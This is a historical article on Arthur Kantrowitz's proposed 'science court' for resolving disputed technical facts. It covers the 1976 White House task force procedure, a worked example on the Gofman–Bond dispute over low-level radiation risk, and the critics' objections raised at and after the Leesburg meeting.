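# The Science Court: Arthur Kantrowitz's Proposal for Judging Disputed Technical Risks

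## Disputes between experts and Kantrowitz's first proposal, 1967–1975

A science court is a public hearing on a disputed technical question. Expert advocates argue the opposing sides before a panel of neutral scientists, the panel rules on the facts, and elected officials or regulators decide what to do about them. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, an industrial laboratory in Massachusetts, proposed one in 1967 under the name "Institution for Scientific Judgment". In 1976 a White House task force chaired by Kantrowitz developed the idea into a procedure, and for about a year a trial run looked likely. Nobody has held a full-scale science court, though people have continued to propose versions of it.

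Kantrowitz proposed the science court at a time when American scientists were arguing in public about nuclear power, supersonic aircraft, pesticides and missile defence. Officials who asked for expert advice on these subjects often got two confident but incompatible answers.

### The 1967 proposal

Kantrowitz first presented his plan to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 16 March 1967 (Field 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*) and published it the same year in the journal *Science*. According to *Science Court* (Jurs 2010), a law professor's history of the idea, the article starts from what Kantrowitz called a mixed decision, a public decision that depends on both scientific facts and political or moral choices. The science editor Eugene Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, gave the example of the Reagan administration's plan in the 1980s for a shield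 in space against ballistic missiles. The plan raised the technical questions of whether engineers could build a working shield and how its cost would compare with that of other technical means to the same end. It also raised the political question of whether the United States should deploy one, on which a physicist has no more standing than any other voter.

Kantrowitz was concerned with mixed decisions that the government had to make while specialists still disagreed about questions at the edge of research. These decisions are hard because an official cannot simply ask the experts for their consensus.

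Governments usually referred such cases to a scientific advisory committee. Kantrowitz thought these committees unfit for the job because members had often made up their minds beforehand and were barely accountable to the public. A specialist who has worked for years on reactor safety usually has a view on reactors, and when a committee of such people issues one agreed statement, an outsider cannot tell how much of it rests on measurements and how much on what the members want built. Courts offered no ready alternative. Harold Korn, a legal scholar who reviewed their handling of technical evidence in 1966, concluded that the system had "an extreme tolerance for low-accuracy results" (quoted in Jurs).

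Kantrowitz proposed three changes to the way governments took scientific advice:

- Separate the scientific question from the political or moral one, and have scientists answer only the scientific part.
- Separate the judge from the advocate, because someone who is pressing for one answer lacks the detachment to choose fairly among several.
- Publish the findings, so that others can use the reasoning in later cases and can hold the judges to account for it.

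Critics would later deny that anyone can make the first of these separations cleanly. The other two changes address the faults Kantrowitz saw in committees. He did not expect to find experts without opinions, so under his plan they would argue and other people would judge. Anyone who doubted the judges could read their reasons. The article drew little attention when it came out, and Kantrowitz did not return to the subject in print at any length until 1975. In the meantime, two other writers examined what an argument between experts can settle, drawing on disputes they had watched closely.

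### Mazur and the anatomy of a dispute

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University with earlier degrees in physics and engineering, did not know of Kantrowitz's article when he wrote *Disputes Between Experts* (1973). He compared the 1950s fight over adding fluoride to drinking water with the then-current one over radiation from nuclear power plants. Fluorine and radiation both kill in large doses, and in each controversy the experts disagreed about what tiny doses do over many years.

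Mazur compared passages from the two literatures and found that many would fit either controversy if a noun were changed. The most common tactic was to declare that there was "no evidence" for the other side's claim. John Gofman, a professor of medical physics at Berkeley and the best-known critic of the radiation limits, used it as a critic twelve years after he had used it to defend nuclear energy.

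In late 1969 Gofman and his colleague Arthur Tamplin claimed that radiation at the federal limit would cause between 16,000 and 32,000 extra cases of cancer and leukaemia a year in the United States. Victor Bond of the Brookhaven National Laboratory put the figure well below one. The two estimates looked impossible to reconcile. Mazur explained that both sides had multiplied a risk per unit of dose by the dose and by the population.

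| | Gofman | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per million people per millirem | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| Dose per person per year (millirem) | 170 | 0.001 |
| Population (millions) | 200 | 200 |
| Extra cancers per year | about 32,000 | 0.02 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the doses they used. Gofman was calculating the harm that the rules would permit, so he used the average of 170 millirem that the regulations allowed, while Bond was calculating the harm that the plants were doing and used his own estimate of what people actually received. Both doses could therefore be right, and a patient chairman could have quickly cleared up the difference.

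The remaining factor of about nine is harder to remove. Gofman assumed that radiation raises the rate of every kind of cancer. Bond counted only leukaemia and thyroid cancer, which make up roughly a tenth of American cases and which nearly everyone agreed radiation could cause. The evidence for other cancers was thin. One study of atomic bomb survivors found 17 lung cancers where the researchers expected 9, and 6 breast cancers where they expected about 1.5. The researchers took these figures as signs of a real effect, but a reviewer thought small biases in the data might explain them. Mazur held that not enough was known to call either man's choice correct.

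He found the same thing in the dispute over the shape of the curve that relates dose to cancer. On a linear curve, any dose does some harm. On a threshold curve, doses below a certain level do practically none. Robley Evans had collected records of radium workers and found no cancers among the 183 people in his three lowest dose groups, which he read as evidence for a threshold. Gofman and Tamplin took the group with the most informative numbers, 14 cancers among 40 people at a median dose of 5.5 microcuries, worked out a rate per microcurie, and applied it to the 80 people who had received a hundredth of that dose. The linear curve predicted 0.28 of a cancer among them. Cancers come in whole numbers, so one should expect to see none, and Evans's data therefore also fitted the linear curve.

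Public argument made the dispute worse. Between October 1969 and March 1971, Gofman and Tamplin raised their estimate of the annual harm from 16,000 cases to perhaps 100,000, and went from advising a tenfold cut in the limit to advising no release of radiation at all. Mazur thought this was what happens to people in any bitter quarrel, though their opponents might take it as a sign of a weak case. He quoted a supporter of nuclear power who admitted that he now resented all criticism of it, whatever its merits.

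Mazur then considered ways of handling such disputes. Officials could ignore the critics, but this tends to embitter them, and he thought it might help explain why fluoridation had lost over 60 per cent of 1,139 local referenda. The experts could work out their differences together, though he doubted that they would once politics had polarised them. Journals could referee the critics' work like any other paper, but referees who held the majority view on an ambiguous point might in effect outvote the critic and call him wrong.

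Kantrowitz preferred to let the experts confront each other before a panel of judges with no stake in the outcome. The judges would be competent scientists, ideally from outside the disputed field, since outsiders were less likely to have settled opinions about its ambiguities. They might decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but not whether that many cancers was acceptable in return for electricity. Polarisation could even be useful at this stage, since extreme positions are easy to tell apart. If the judges found that neither side was mistaken and that the evidence was ambiguous, they would report that, say whether further research could help, and leave policy-makers to proceed on that basis.

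Mazur recognized that a gifted speaker might win on oratory under his scheme, and he named Gofman as such a speaker. He suggested that a university test the procedure by bringing the same question before several panels, each with different advocates. If the panels reached different verdicts, the method was plainly faulty. Mazur thought matching verdicts would justify some confidence in it, but they would show only that the outcome did not depend on who was speaking, since several panels can make the same error.

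In 1974 Mazur and a Syracuse colleague, W. Henry Lambright, circulated a plan for a test of this kind. The physicist Hans Bethe, with whom Mazur had been corresponding about nuclear power, referred him to Kantrowitz, and Mazur learned that Kantrowitz had already proposed the idea. In his memoir *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) acknowledges that Kantrowitz had the idea first and says that the two men differed "more in fervor than substance". Kantrowitz was sure that a science court would work and that the country needed one, while Mazur wanted an experiment and had no settled view on whether a permanent institution was a good idea. They also differed in emphasis, at least in their early articles. Kantrowitz in 1967 wanted "hard scientific fact", in the phrase Jurs quotes, whereas Mazur had just written a long paper on disputes that hard facts could not settle.

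### Weinberg's questions that science cannot answer

Mazur called some of these disputes "trans-scientific," a term he took from the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Science and Trans-Science* (*Minerva*, 1972), Weinberg gave this name to questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's main example was the radiation limit that Gofman and Bond were arguing over. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem, close to the permitted yearly amount, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. Detecting so small a rise would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent. The number needed falls with the square of the size of the effect, so a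 thirtyfold dose, roughly what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, would cut it by a factor of about 900. This agrees with Weinberg's figure of some 10 million mice. Even then, the experimenter would have to guess how the result applied to people.

The other example was the very rare accident. To estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure, engineers draw a tree of possible faults and combine the failure rates of each component, measured in tests. The estimates were around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such numbers because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way a reactor might fail, and nobody can check the total by experience. A direct test would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, during which the estimate predicts about one accident.

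He illustrated the boundary with the safety rods of a boiling water reactor. No competent person disputed that if every rod failed at the moment the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had some further safeguard. Everyone who had studied whether all the rods could fail together thought the probability extremely small, but some called the event incredible and others would not, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

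Weinberg used "trans-science" loosely. He also applied it to the behaviour of particular individuals, which he thought too variable for science to predict, and to the choice of which research to fund, which is a question of value. A correspondent complained in a letter to *Minerva*, under the same title as Weinberg's article, that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters for any tribunal of scientists because, if the data are merely missing, the judges can say what research would supply them, as Mazur wanted his panel to do. If no feasible research could supply them, the judges can usefully report only that they cannot answer the question.

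Weinberg also saw a use for adversarial argument, but a different one from Kantrowitz's. He had in mind proceedings like reactor licensing hearings, in which opponents of a proposed reactor challenged the applicant before a board. He wrote that unambiguously scientific questions should be settled by experiment, publication and peer criticism. Lawyers' methods test whether a witness is honest, but science depends on whether he is competent, which cross-examination does not reliably show. When neither existing knowledge nor reasonably quick and cheap research can answer a question, honesty becomes as important as competence, because somebody has to admit where the knowledge stops. Neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation had been quite willing to do so. Weinberg thought a formal confrontation could force the admission.

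In the case of the supersonic airliner, Kantrowitz would divide the work among ordinary science, a hearing and politics. He regarded ordinary science as having settled that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. How much the aircraft's exhaust would thin the ozone layer was partly uncertain, and a hearing might help clarify it. Whether to build the aircraft was a political decision.

This contradicts Kantrowitz only on paper, because the two men were mostly talking about the same cases. Kantrowitz wanted advocates to argue scientific questions in front of scientists, but he cared about decisions that could not wait for a consensus, and Weinberg counted a question as trans-scientific if research could not answer it in reasonable time at reasonable expense. They disagreed about the purpose of the hearing. Weinberg expected it to mark the limits of knowledge and help weigh the ethical issues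 behind the choice, while Kantrowitz wanted a finding of fact with the ethics left out. For a reactor accident with a probability of one in ten million, it is not clear what such a finding could contain beyond a statement that nobody knows.

### The 1975 version and its name

Kantrowitz returned to the subject in 1975 with "Controlling Technology Democratically" in *American Scientist*. According to Mazur, he had by then worked Mazur's ideas into his own. He repeated the three principles of 1967. Jurs reports that he also let each advocate cross-examine the other side and called for "a group of distinguished people who will devote themselves to scientific judgment", because judging was so critical to the result.

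Cross-examination addressed a complaint that runs through Kantrowitz's writing. Experts made contradictory technical claims in public, as the magazine Persuasion puts it in *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, and nobody challenged them there. A rival specialist knows which assumption a calculation's result depends on, which a senator or journalist usually does not. Kantrowitz later made this a general rule, quoted by Field, that a scientist who tells the public or officials what the facts are should be ready to take questions from "expert adversaries in the scientific community".

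The standing group of judges was a bigger step. A committee that meets once and dissolves has little authority to lose. People who judge many disputes get better at it and have a reputation to protect, but their judgments also come to carry much more weight than a single committee's would. Jurs sees the two additions as a shift from a temporary panel of advisers to a true and permanent court.

Kantrowitz usually called his proposal the Institution for Scientific Judgment, a name Mazur thought so cumbersome that it needed a nickname. As far as Mazur knew, the journalist Daniel Greenberg was the first to call it the "science court", in a mocking article in his newsletter, *Science & Government*, on 15 February 1976. Two weeks later the *New York Times* used the phrase alongside a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Usage varied for a while. In May, *Advisory group recommends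 test of science court*, an article in *Physics Today*, used "scientific court" in its text. In the same article Kantrowitz said that the hearing would be more than "just one more panel of experts" for opponents to dismiss as a mouthpiece of the establishment.

The new name invited that suspicion. Critics soon wrote about a "supreme court" of science, and Mazur thought the phrase reminded people of Galileo's time, when established authority could dictate that the sun went round the earth. He and Kantrowitz had instead wanted a place where anyone's authority could be challenged. He acknowledged that the image had also brought the proposal a great deal of attention. Kantrowitz (1993), in *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, called accepting the journalists' term "a mistake" that had led to much confusion. Greenberg's courtroom image did have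 a basis in the proposal, since Kantrowitz had asked for advocates, cross-examination and a permanent bench a year before Greenberg wrote.

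## The procedure the 1976 task force designed

The idea already had a foothold in the White House by the time the nickname reached the newspapers. The Presidential Advisory Group on Anticipated Advances in Science and Technology, which advised President Gerald Ford, recommended that the government try a science court as an experiment. William O. Baker, the president of Bell Laboratories, chaired the group. A small task force under Kantrowitz took on the design. According to Physics Today, it had two other members in May 1976: Frederick Seitz, the president of Rockefeller University, and Donald Kennedy, a biologist at Stanford. Kantrowitz also arranged for Mazur to be a member, and Mazur remembers being the only one none of the others had heard of.

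The task force had to find out whether a science court could work and to write rules for running one. Kantrowitz also wanted the procedure ready before Congress finished creating a new White House science office. He hoped that after a number of trial runs the court would be ready to settle whatever disputes came to it.

In August, Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1976) set out the plan in *Science* in a four-page interim report, *The Science Court Experiment*. Philip Abelson, the journal's editor, accepted it without peer review, and Mazur says that he and Kantrowitz wrote most of it. The report left a good deal open. Jeffrey Martin (1979), a young lawyer, gave the fullest account of the steps in *Procedures for Decisionmaking under Conditions of Scientific Uncertainty*, after receiving comments from Kantrowitz. Martin also included some points on which people seemed to agree at a public meeting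 in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, so his version is a little more developed.

"We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth," the task force wrote, in a passage that Field quotes. It promised "defensible, credible, technical bases for urgent policy decisions". Findings would have "presumptive validity", which means that officials would treat them as correct until somebody showed otherwise. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, added that a finding would hold only until new evidence arose.

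### Choosing a dispute and paying for it

In Martin's account, a small administrative body would approach a government agency that had a decision to make and arrange a hearing on one issue before it. The agency would also have to give both sides the relevant nonpublic information in its files. Otherwise, a critic of a reactor or a drug would have less information than the other side.

The issue had to contain scientific questions separable from the choice of policy, have two sides, and be small enough for one scientist on each side to present that side's whole case in a single proceeding. The examples Martin quotes from the task force are whether to ban fluorocarbons because of their effect on the ozone layer and whether the food colouring Red Dye No. 40 was safer than Red Dye No. 2.

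The fluorocarbon example is a policy question, which the judges could not have answered as it stands. The advocates would have had to extract the factual questions on which the choice depended, such as how much ozone a given release of fluorocarbons would destroy. The dye example looks more factual, but Martin points out a difficulty with words like "safe". He borrows a distinction between risk (the probability and severity of a harm), which can in principle be measured, and safety, which depends on how much risk people will accept. If both dyes cause the same kind of tumour, the safer dye is the one that causes fewer, but if one causes tumours and the other allergies, somebody has to decide how many allergies are as bad as one tumour.

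The procedure required two sides. Martin notes that the task force offered no procedure for disputes with three or more positions, which are common in science. Nobody could order anyone to appear, and Kantrowitz told Physics Today that the first case should be one where "both sides genuinely seek an opportunity to be heard".

Money would come from Congress, the agency or private donors, and it had to cover both sides. The task force wanted the advocates to have equal means, so that only skill in presentation could give either an advantage. According to Jurs, it proposed a National Science Foundation grant for the first case. Cost estimates for a first year of hearings ranged from $1 million to $10 million. Supporters accepted that some technical disagreements did not justify the expense.

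### Advocates, judges and referee

Each side would have a case manager, the task force's term for an expert advocate. The organisers would invite interested groups to submit proposals and choose among them by methods like those the government used "in selecting contractors for other purposes", as Jurs quotes the report. Martin compares this to a bidding process and describes an alternative, more like an election, in which the organisers poll the interested groups for a nominee. Under either method, the organisers would check that the candidate knew the subject and could represent the side properly.

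The choice of case manager matters more than the choice of lawyer in an ordinary trial, because a case manager argues the case like a lawyer and, in Martin's version, also answers the questions like an expert witness. A side with sound evidence but a poor case manager would have nobody else to present its case. The report did not make clear whether other scientists could help the case manager.

To find the three judges, the organisers would ask scientific societies for names and screen the candidates for competence and bias. The report, as Field quotes it, called for "established experts in areas adjacent to the dispute" and excluded both researchers in the disputed area and people with a predisposing bias. Nobody specified how far from the dispute an "adjacent" area had to be. For a dispute about radiation and cancer, a statistician is probably far enough and a radiologist probably is not,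 but a geneticist who has spent years on mutations in mice could be judged either way.

The case managers would then examine the proposed judges, the referee and the rules. The hearing could start only when both had accepted all of these or agreed on changes. Both would also sign an undertaking to see the hearing through to the end. Because each side had a veto, neither could credibly complain afterwards that the panel was packed. But a side that did not want a hearing could also keep objecting until the organisers gave up.

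Under the experimental design, judges would serve for one case, whereas Kantrowitz had asked in 1975 for a standing group devoted to judging. Field, who was in the audience at the Leesburg meeting, has long thought the proposal closer to arbitration than to a court, partly because the panels would be temporary.

The referee would run the proceedings and enforce the rules. The task force suggested a scientist advised by a lawyer, so that "full responsibility for this procedure can be retained by the scientific community", as quoted by Field. According to Martin, one of the three judges could also serve as referee. That would save a salary, but the same person would then rule on whether questions were fair and help judge the answers.

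### Statements of fact

Most of the work would come before the hearing. Each case manager would write out his side's claims as a series of statements of fact, ranked by their importance to the issue. The statements would draw on experimental data, inferences from those data and observations of nature. The task force defined a scientific fact, in a phrase Martin quotes, as "a result, or more frequently the anticipated result, of an experiment" or an observation of nature. The word "anticipated" let in predictions, so a claim about the cancers that a dose of radiation would cause counts as a fact even if nobody has received that dose.

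The judges would strike from the lists any statement that expressed a preference. Martin notes that the report did not define "value", and so gave the judges no principle for telling values from facts.

A case at the Food and Drug Administration had recently shown why the step was worth trying. The agency asked a committee of toxicology advisers whether an experiment provided "evidence" that Red Dye No. 2 caused cancer. The committee could not agree on what counted as evidence, and each member voted using whatever definition he felt comfortable with. It then reported that the dye had safety problems. Martin says this left the head of the agency with no real way to tell whether there was the "substantial evidence" that the law required. Under the science court's rules, the judges would have rejected "has safety problems" on first reading, and an advocate would have had to replace it with something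 like a number of tumours in a number of rats at a given dose.

Each case manager would then receive the other's list and accept or challenge every statement on it. The organisers would immediately publish the accepted statements as the science court's first result. Mazur considers this the task force's most important addition to the earlier proposals. He and Kantrowitz had thought about how to settle disagreements, while the new step produced a list of points both sides accepted, which would be useful even if the hearing never took place.

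The case managers would take the challenged statements to mediation and try to narrow their differences, perhaps by adding a condition to a claim or giving a range instead of a single number. Statements they agreed on would join the published list, and the rest would go forward to argument.

### Oral or written argument

While the task force was still drafting, its members and other interested people disagreed about whether the advocates should argue aloud or in writing. Kantrowitz had called for cross-examination the year before, but by May 1976 he seems to have had some sympathy for written argument. He told Physics Today that it would leave little room for dramatic confrontations, and that the issues would be dramatic enough "without the petty drama of verbal clashes".

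Written arguments would reduce the influence of gifted speakers, which had worried Mazur in 1973, and would let judges check calculations more carefully than they could while someone was talking. Field adds that it is hard to see how a witness's manner helps anyone choose between two scientific claims. He also warns that formal hearings with cross-examination, which American agencies sometimes use to make rules, can be slow. One, on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts, lasted more than ten years and filled over 7,700 pages of transcript.

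The main argument for oral debate is that it allows follow-up questions. If a scientist replying in writing passes over a weak assumption in his calculation, his opponent has to write again to point this out, whereas in person the opponent can ask again immediately. Weinberg wanted confrontation because somebody had to admit where the knowledge stopped, and that admission is easier to avoid in a document. Martin also lists public argument among the scheme's premises, since its supporters thought that scientists working in private too easily mistook their policy preferences for scientific judgments. Publishing the papers would formally satisfy that premise, though few citizens would read them.

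Kantrowitz proposed to find the best balance of speech and writing by holding a series of hearings with different mixtures and comparing the results. The procedure Martin describes uses both. Each case manager would write a paper on every statement still in dispute and send it to the judges and the opposing case manager. He could cite any relevant evidence, including testimony that exclusionary rules would keep out of American courts. The judges and the opposing case manager would then question him about the paper in a public session. Afterward the two sides would go through mediation again, on the theory that people may be more willing to modify their position when they have just heard it attacked.

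The task force wanted each case manager to be free to "cross-examine completely the positions taken by his adversary". Field quotes this phrase and comments that nobody can be sure exactly what it meant. The wording refers to positions rather than people, though, which would rule out the trial lawyer's habit of attacking a witness's character. By 1977 Kantrowitz was describing an analogue of cross-examination.

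### What the judges could report

At the end the judges would write an opinion on the statements that neither mediation had settled. According to Jurs, the published result would have three parts:

- statements that neither side contested;
- contested statements, each with the judges' finding;
- points on which the judges could make no finding, because there was no basis for one.

The task force expected the judges to attach a probability or a margin of error to many of their findings. The judges could also say what research would help, but not what anyone should do. A report that the National Academy of Sciences issued the same year on fluorocarbons and the ozone layer would have broken this rule. Martin mentions a federal consumer-safety commissioner who criticised the report for recommending a two-year delay in regulation. A science court could have estimated how much ozone two more years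 of spray cans would destroy and how uncertain that estimate was, but others would have decided whether to wait.

Field reports that the task force defended the restriction with Pascal's definition of tyranny, the extension of authority beyond competence. It feared that scientific advisers might impose their own values on other people.

In some cases, though, the judges could follow the rule against recommending policy and still decide it. American food law contained a provision, the Delaney amendment, that forbade any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Martin cites it as a good way to limit advisers' discretion, because Congress had already settled the policy and left them only the factual question. But if a science court's judges found that a dye caused tumours in rats, a ban would follow automatically, and all three would know this when they wrote the finding.

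### The radiation limit as a worked case

The dispute over low-level radiation predates the task force's procedure, but its numbers are simple enough for the procedure to handle. Gofman and Tamplin wanted the government to cut the radiation limit, and Bond was among their opponents. The issue therefore has two sides, at least on the surface, and concerns a general rule rather than a single plant. Field thinks a science court would be most useful for general rules.

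Suppose the critics' case manager opens by stating that the present limit is dangerously high and kills 32,000 Americans a year. The judges strike out "dangerously high". The rest is a factual claim, which the other side challenges because it describes deaths happening now, while the plants release only a tiny fraction of what the rules permit. In mediation, the critics could restate it to say that if every American received the permitted average of 170 millirem each year, the radiation would cause about 32,000 cancer deaths a year.

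The new wording makes it possible to calculate the number in dispute, which is the number of deaths per person-rem (one rem received by one person). The permitted dose is 170 millirem, or 0.17 rem. If 200 million people each received that dose, the total would be 34 million person-rem a year. Dividing 32,000 deaths by 34 million gives 0.00094 deaths per person-rem, or about 940 per million person-rem.

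In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published an estimate that the same exposure would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year. The same division gives 88 to 441 deaths per million person-rem, which matches the committee's own coefficients of 87 and 458 apart from rounding. Bond's figure of 0.1 cancers per million people per millirem equals 100 cancers per million person-rem, close to the bottom of the Academy's range.

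Each of these coefficients can be applied to both the permitted dose and the dose Bond thought people actually received from nuclear plants. He put the actual dose at 0.001 millirem a year, or 200 person-rem for the whole country.

| Source of the coefficient | Deaths per million person-rem | Deaths a year if everyone receives 170 millirem | Deaths a year if everyone receives 0.001 millirem |
|---|---|---|---|
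| Gofman and Tamplin | 941 | 32,000 | 0.19 |
| Academy, high | 441 | 15,000 | 0.09 |
| Bond | 100 | 3,400 | 0.02 |
| Academy, low | 88 | 3,000 | 0.02 |

As Mazur had found, the choice of dose accounts for most of the gap. The two doses differ by a factor of 170,000, while the highest and lowest coefficients differ by a factor of only about 11.

Much of this could go on the list of agreed statements. Both sides could accept the multiplication and what the rules permit, and perhaps an estimate of what the plants were releasing, which can be measured. They would also have to say whether 32,000 meant cases or deaths, since people quoted the number both ways. If it meant cases and half of them were fatal, Gofman's figure would become 16,000 deaths, just above the top of the Academy's range.

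The judges would then have to deal with the coefficient. The Academy's range came from four combinations of assumptions about how radiation causes cancer. The first assumption was whether a dose adds a fixed number of cancers or raises the existing cancer rate by a fixed percentage. The percentage version predicts more deaths because cancer becomes much more common with age, so the extra risk grows too. The second was whether the effect lasts for 30 years or for life. The fixed-number version gave 87 deaths per million person-rem if the effect lasted 30 years and 101 if it lasted for life. The percentage version gave 160 and 458.

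The top of the range therefore depended heavily on what happens to irradiated people after 30 years, and in 1972 only 27 years had passed since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The judges could have reported that nobody yet knew which assumption was right and that continued study of the survivors would help to answer the question. The task force wanted this kind of research advice from them. The judges could also have found that Gofman's figure of 940 was higher than the result of any of the four combinations, though we can only guess whether they would have called it wrong or merely unsupported.

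Every row of the table assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses. Counting in person-rem is correct only under this assumption, because it treats a small dose to many people as equal to a large dose to a few. Robley Evans, who read his radium records as evidence for a threshold, would have rejected the unit. He would have needed a third case manager, and the procedure had no place for one. The judges could not have settled the question either, if Weinberg was right that a direct test at these doses would take millions or billions of mice. It belongs in the part of the report for unanswered questions, and the judges' finding on the coefficient would then have to begin with "if the effect is proportional to dose".

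None of this settles whether to lower the limit. Someone who accepts the lowest coefficient in the table might still want a lower limit because plants that release a hundred-thousandth of their allowance evidently do not need it. Someone who accepts Gofman's coefficient might leave the limit alone because nobody receives anything close to the permitted dose. They disagree about whether a regulator should judge a rule by what it allows or by what happens under it, and three scientists from adjacent fields have no special authority on that question.

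The dispute went to an advisory committee, the kind of body Kantrowitz distrusted. Edward Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* traces the creation of the Academy's committee to Gofman's Senate testimony in early 1970. The committee had no case managers or cross-examination, and it gave officials a range of estimates with the assumptions behind each end. A science court might have reached much the same range, but it would also have made Gofman and his opponents go through the estimate line by line and say which parts they accepted, which an ordinary advisory committee does not do.

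## The Leesburg meeting and the arguments for and against

The task force announced the Leesburg meeting, where anyone could comment on the plan, in its interim report. According to Jurs, more than 250 people attended that September. Field remembers an "electric" atmosphere in which people proposed noble experiments and prominent officials promised to support them. The Department of Commerce published the proceedings the following year.

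Accounts of the audience's reaction to the proposal differ. Kantrowitz wrote that on the whole the meeting had endorsed it, with "notable exceptions". E. M. Leeper, reporting for the magazine *BioScience*, thought the opponents were "clearly in the minority". Wil Lepkowski of *Nature* called the meeting a "mélange of speculation" at which "nothing was really decided". These accounts, all of which Jurs collects, are compatible, since most of the audience could have favored the proposal without the meeting deciding anything.

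Howard Markey, a federal judge who criticised the proposal, reported that its supporters and at least some of its opponents favoured holding one science court as an experiment, which even someone who expected it to fail could support. The endorsements that followed also seem to have been for a test. Jurs writes that by January 1977 twenty-eight scientific organisations, including the American Physical Society and the American Chemical Society, had given their support, but the *New York Times* headline he cites describes 28 "leaders" endorsing a test. Kantrowitz left Leesburg believing that the only remaining obstacle was getting money from the National Science Foundation.

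The critics made their case in letters, law reviews and science journals over the next five years. Mazur summarised their arguments in *Minerva* in 1977, and Kantrowitz replied to them several times, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* among other places. Five complaints came up repeatedly.

### Facts, values and the choice of question

Earl Callen, a physicist, objected before the meeting in a letter that *Science* printed in September. He doubted the first step of the procedure, in which the judges isolate the facts and consider them alone, because he thought facts could not be separated so easily from the rest of a dispute. Barry Casper, also a physicist, argued in *Science* that choosing the significant questions generally involves political and value judgments. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science at Cornell, made a similar criticism.

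Callen objected to the wording of claims, and the task force responded by having the judges edit the statements of fact. That editing does not resolve Casper's objection, which was about the choice of question. In the radiation dispute, one could ask about deaths from the permitted dose or from the dose people actually received, and that choice accounted for most of the gap between Gofman and Bond. Neither question contains a value word, but whoever chooses one for the hearing largely determines what the headline will be.

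Field defends separating facts from norms because almost all American legal process depends on it, and because the Seventh Amendment restricts how far any court may re-examine a fact that a jury has tried. He also thinks that giving up the attempt would make people's goals more likely to drive the "scientific" findings. A 1993 federal report issued under Vice President Al Gore concluded that the science court had withered "largely because it is doubtful that scientific and policy issues can be separated", especially in risk assessments on emotional subjects. Field asked whether this made a science court unnecessary or more necessary. Mazur, who later watched university trials of the procedure, reported that the separation never caused a problem there.

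The comparison with juries helps answer Callen's objection but does little to answer Casper's. A jury can decide whether a driver was doing 70 miles an hour because a legislature has already decided that speed matters and that the limit is 60. Usually nobody had made the equivalent decisions for a science court. The task force's procedure contained a partial remedy, though nobody seems to have presented it as one. Each case manager wrote his own list of statements, so the critics could put forward the permitted dose and the industry the actual one, and both answers would appear in the report. Casper's objection therefore applies less to the hearing itself than to the earlier stage, when an agency decides which subjects deserve a hearing. The rule that one scientist on each side must be able to present the whole case pushed that choice towards narrow questions.

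### Whether neutral judges exist

Richard Talbott, writing in *Environmental Law* in 1978, saw a contradiction in the plan for choosing judges. Anyone able to understand the technical issue would probably have already "developed rather clear and firmly held views" on it, and the rules would exclude people with such views. Nelkin agreed that the organisers would not find judges without a predisposition, and thought the method of choosing advocates was no better.

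Kantrowitz answered with a rule that judges should come from adjacent fields, and the case managers' veto as a second safeguard. Jurs adds that these judges, unlike ordinary ones, would not need lessons in basic science.

The rule works for some questions. Checking whether Robley Evans's radium records fit a straight line requires statistics but no experience with radium. Other questions, such as whether an odd growth on a slide is a tumour, depend on practised judgment. Talbott is closer to being right about these, because the people with that practice are the ones in the dispute.

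Judges from neighbouring fields also have opinions that can affect their judgement. Sheila Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, pointed out that experts can disagree honestly because of their training, their employer or their professional standing. Molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may have different ideas of what counts as an adequately controlled experiment. One scientist may insist on comparing treated animals only with untreated animals kept at the same time, while many colleagues also use records of untreated animals from earlier years. A judge who holds the strict view may be certain to reject the main study against the dye, even without having heard of the dye before the panel. The case managers' veto would screen out judges with a stake in the result, but it would catch this predisposition only if the case managers thought to ask about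 it.

Some agencies have aimed for balance instead of neutrality. Jasanoff describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) informally picked members of its Science Advisory Board to cover a range of scientific and philosophical positions. This allows for the fact that scientists have values, but it depends heavily on the honesty of the officials who choose them. The mutual veto protects better against dishonest selection. A science court could combine the two by letting the case managers approve a panel whose members openly lean in different directions, although such a panel would split more often.

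Casper questioned whether the hearing needed judges. Mazur, a member of the task force, concluded after the university trials that judges were probably unnecessary for his original purpose.

### Advocates who want to win

Markey and Nelkin objected that adversarial argument puts winning ahead of truth and is expensive. Talbott thought it was the opposite of how scientists establish facts. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, gave the fullest argument in *The Science Court: Unscientific and Unsound* (1978). He called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding truth because it gives priority to due process, fairness and neutrality. Other critics said the designers had confused a fair hearing with an accurate one.

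A science court hearing could mislead spectators into thinking that experts are evenly divided. If 95 studies point one way and five the other, a fair hearing still gives each side one advocate, the same budget and the same amount of time. The judges are supposed to correct for this in their findings, but they can do so only if they already know the field well enough to see that the evidence favors one side, or if the advocate for the 95 studies points this out.

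The task force could reply that it had promised only a defensible basis for urgent decisions, not the truth. The fair comparison is therefore with the committees, press conferences and petitions that officials had to rely on in 1976. Scientists in public disputes were already acting as advocates, and nobody was assigned to question them.

Field offers a different defence, that the prospect of cross-examination helps settle disputes more than the hearing itself does. He argues that people often fail to see the weak points in their own case until they prepare to face an opponent. He cites an Ontario mediation centre's estimate that only about 5 per cent of the cases begun in the province go to trial, and says that many disputes in the academic experiments also settled early.

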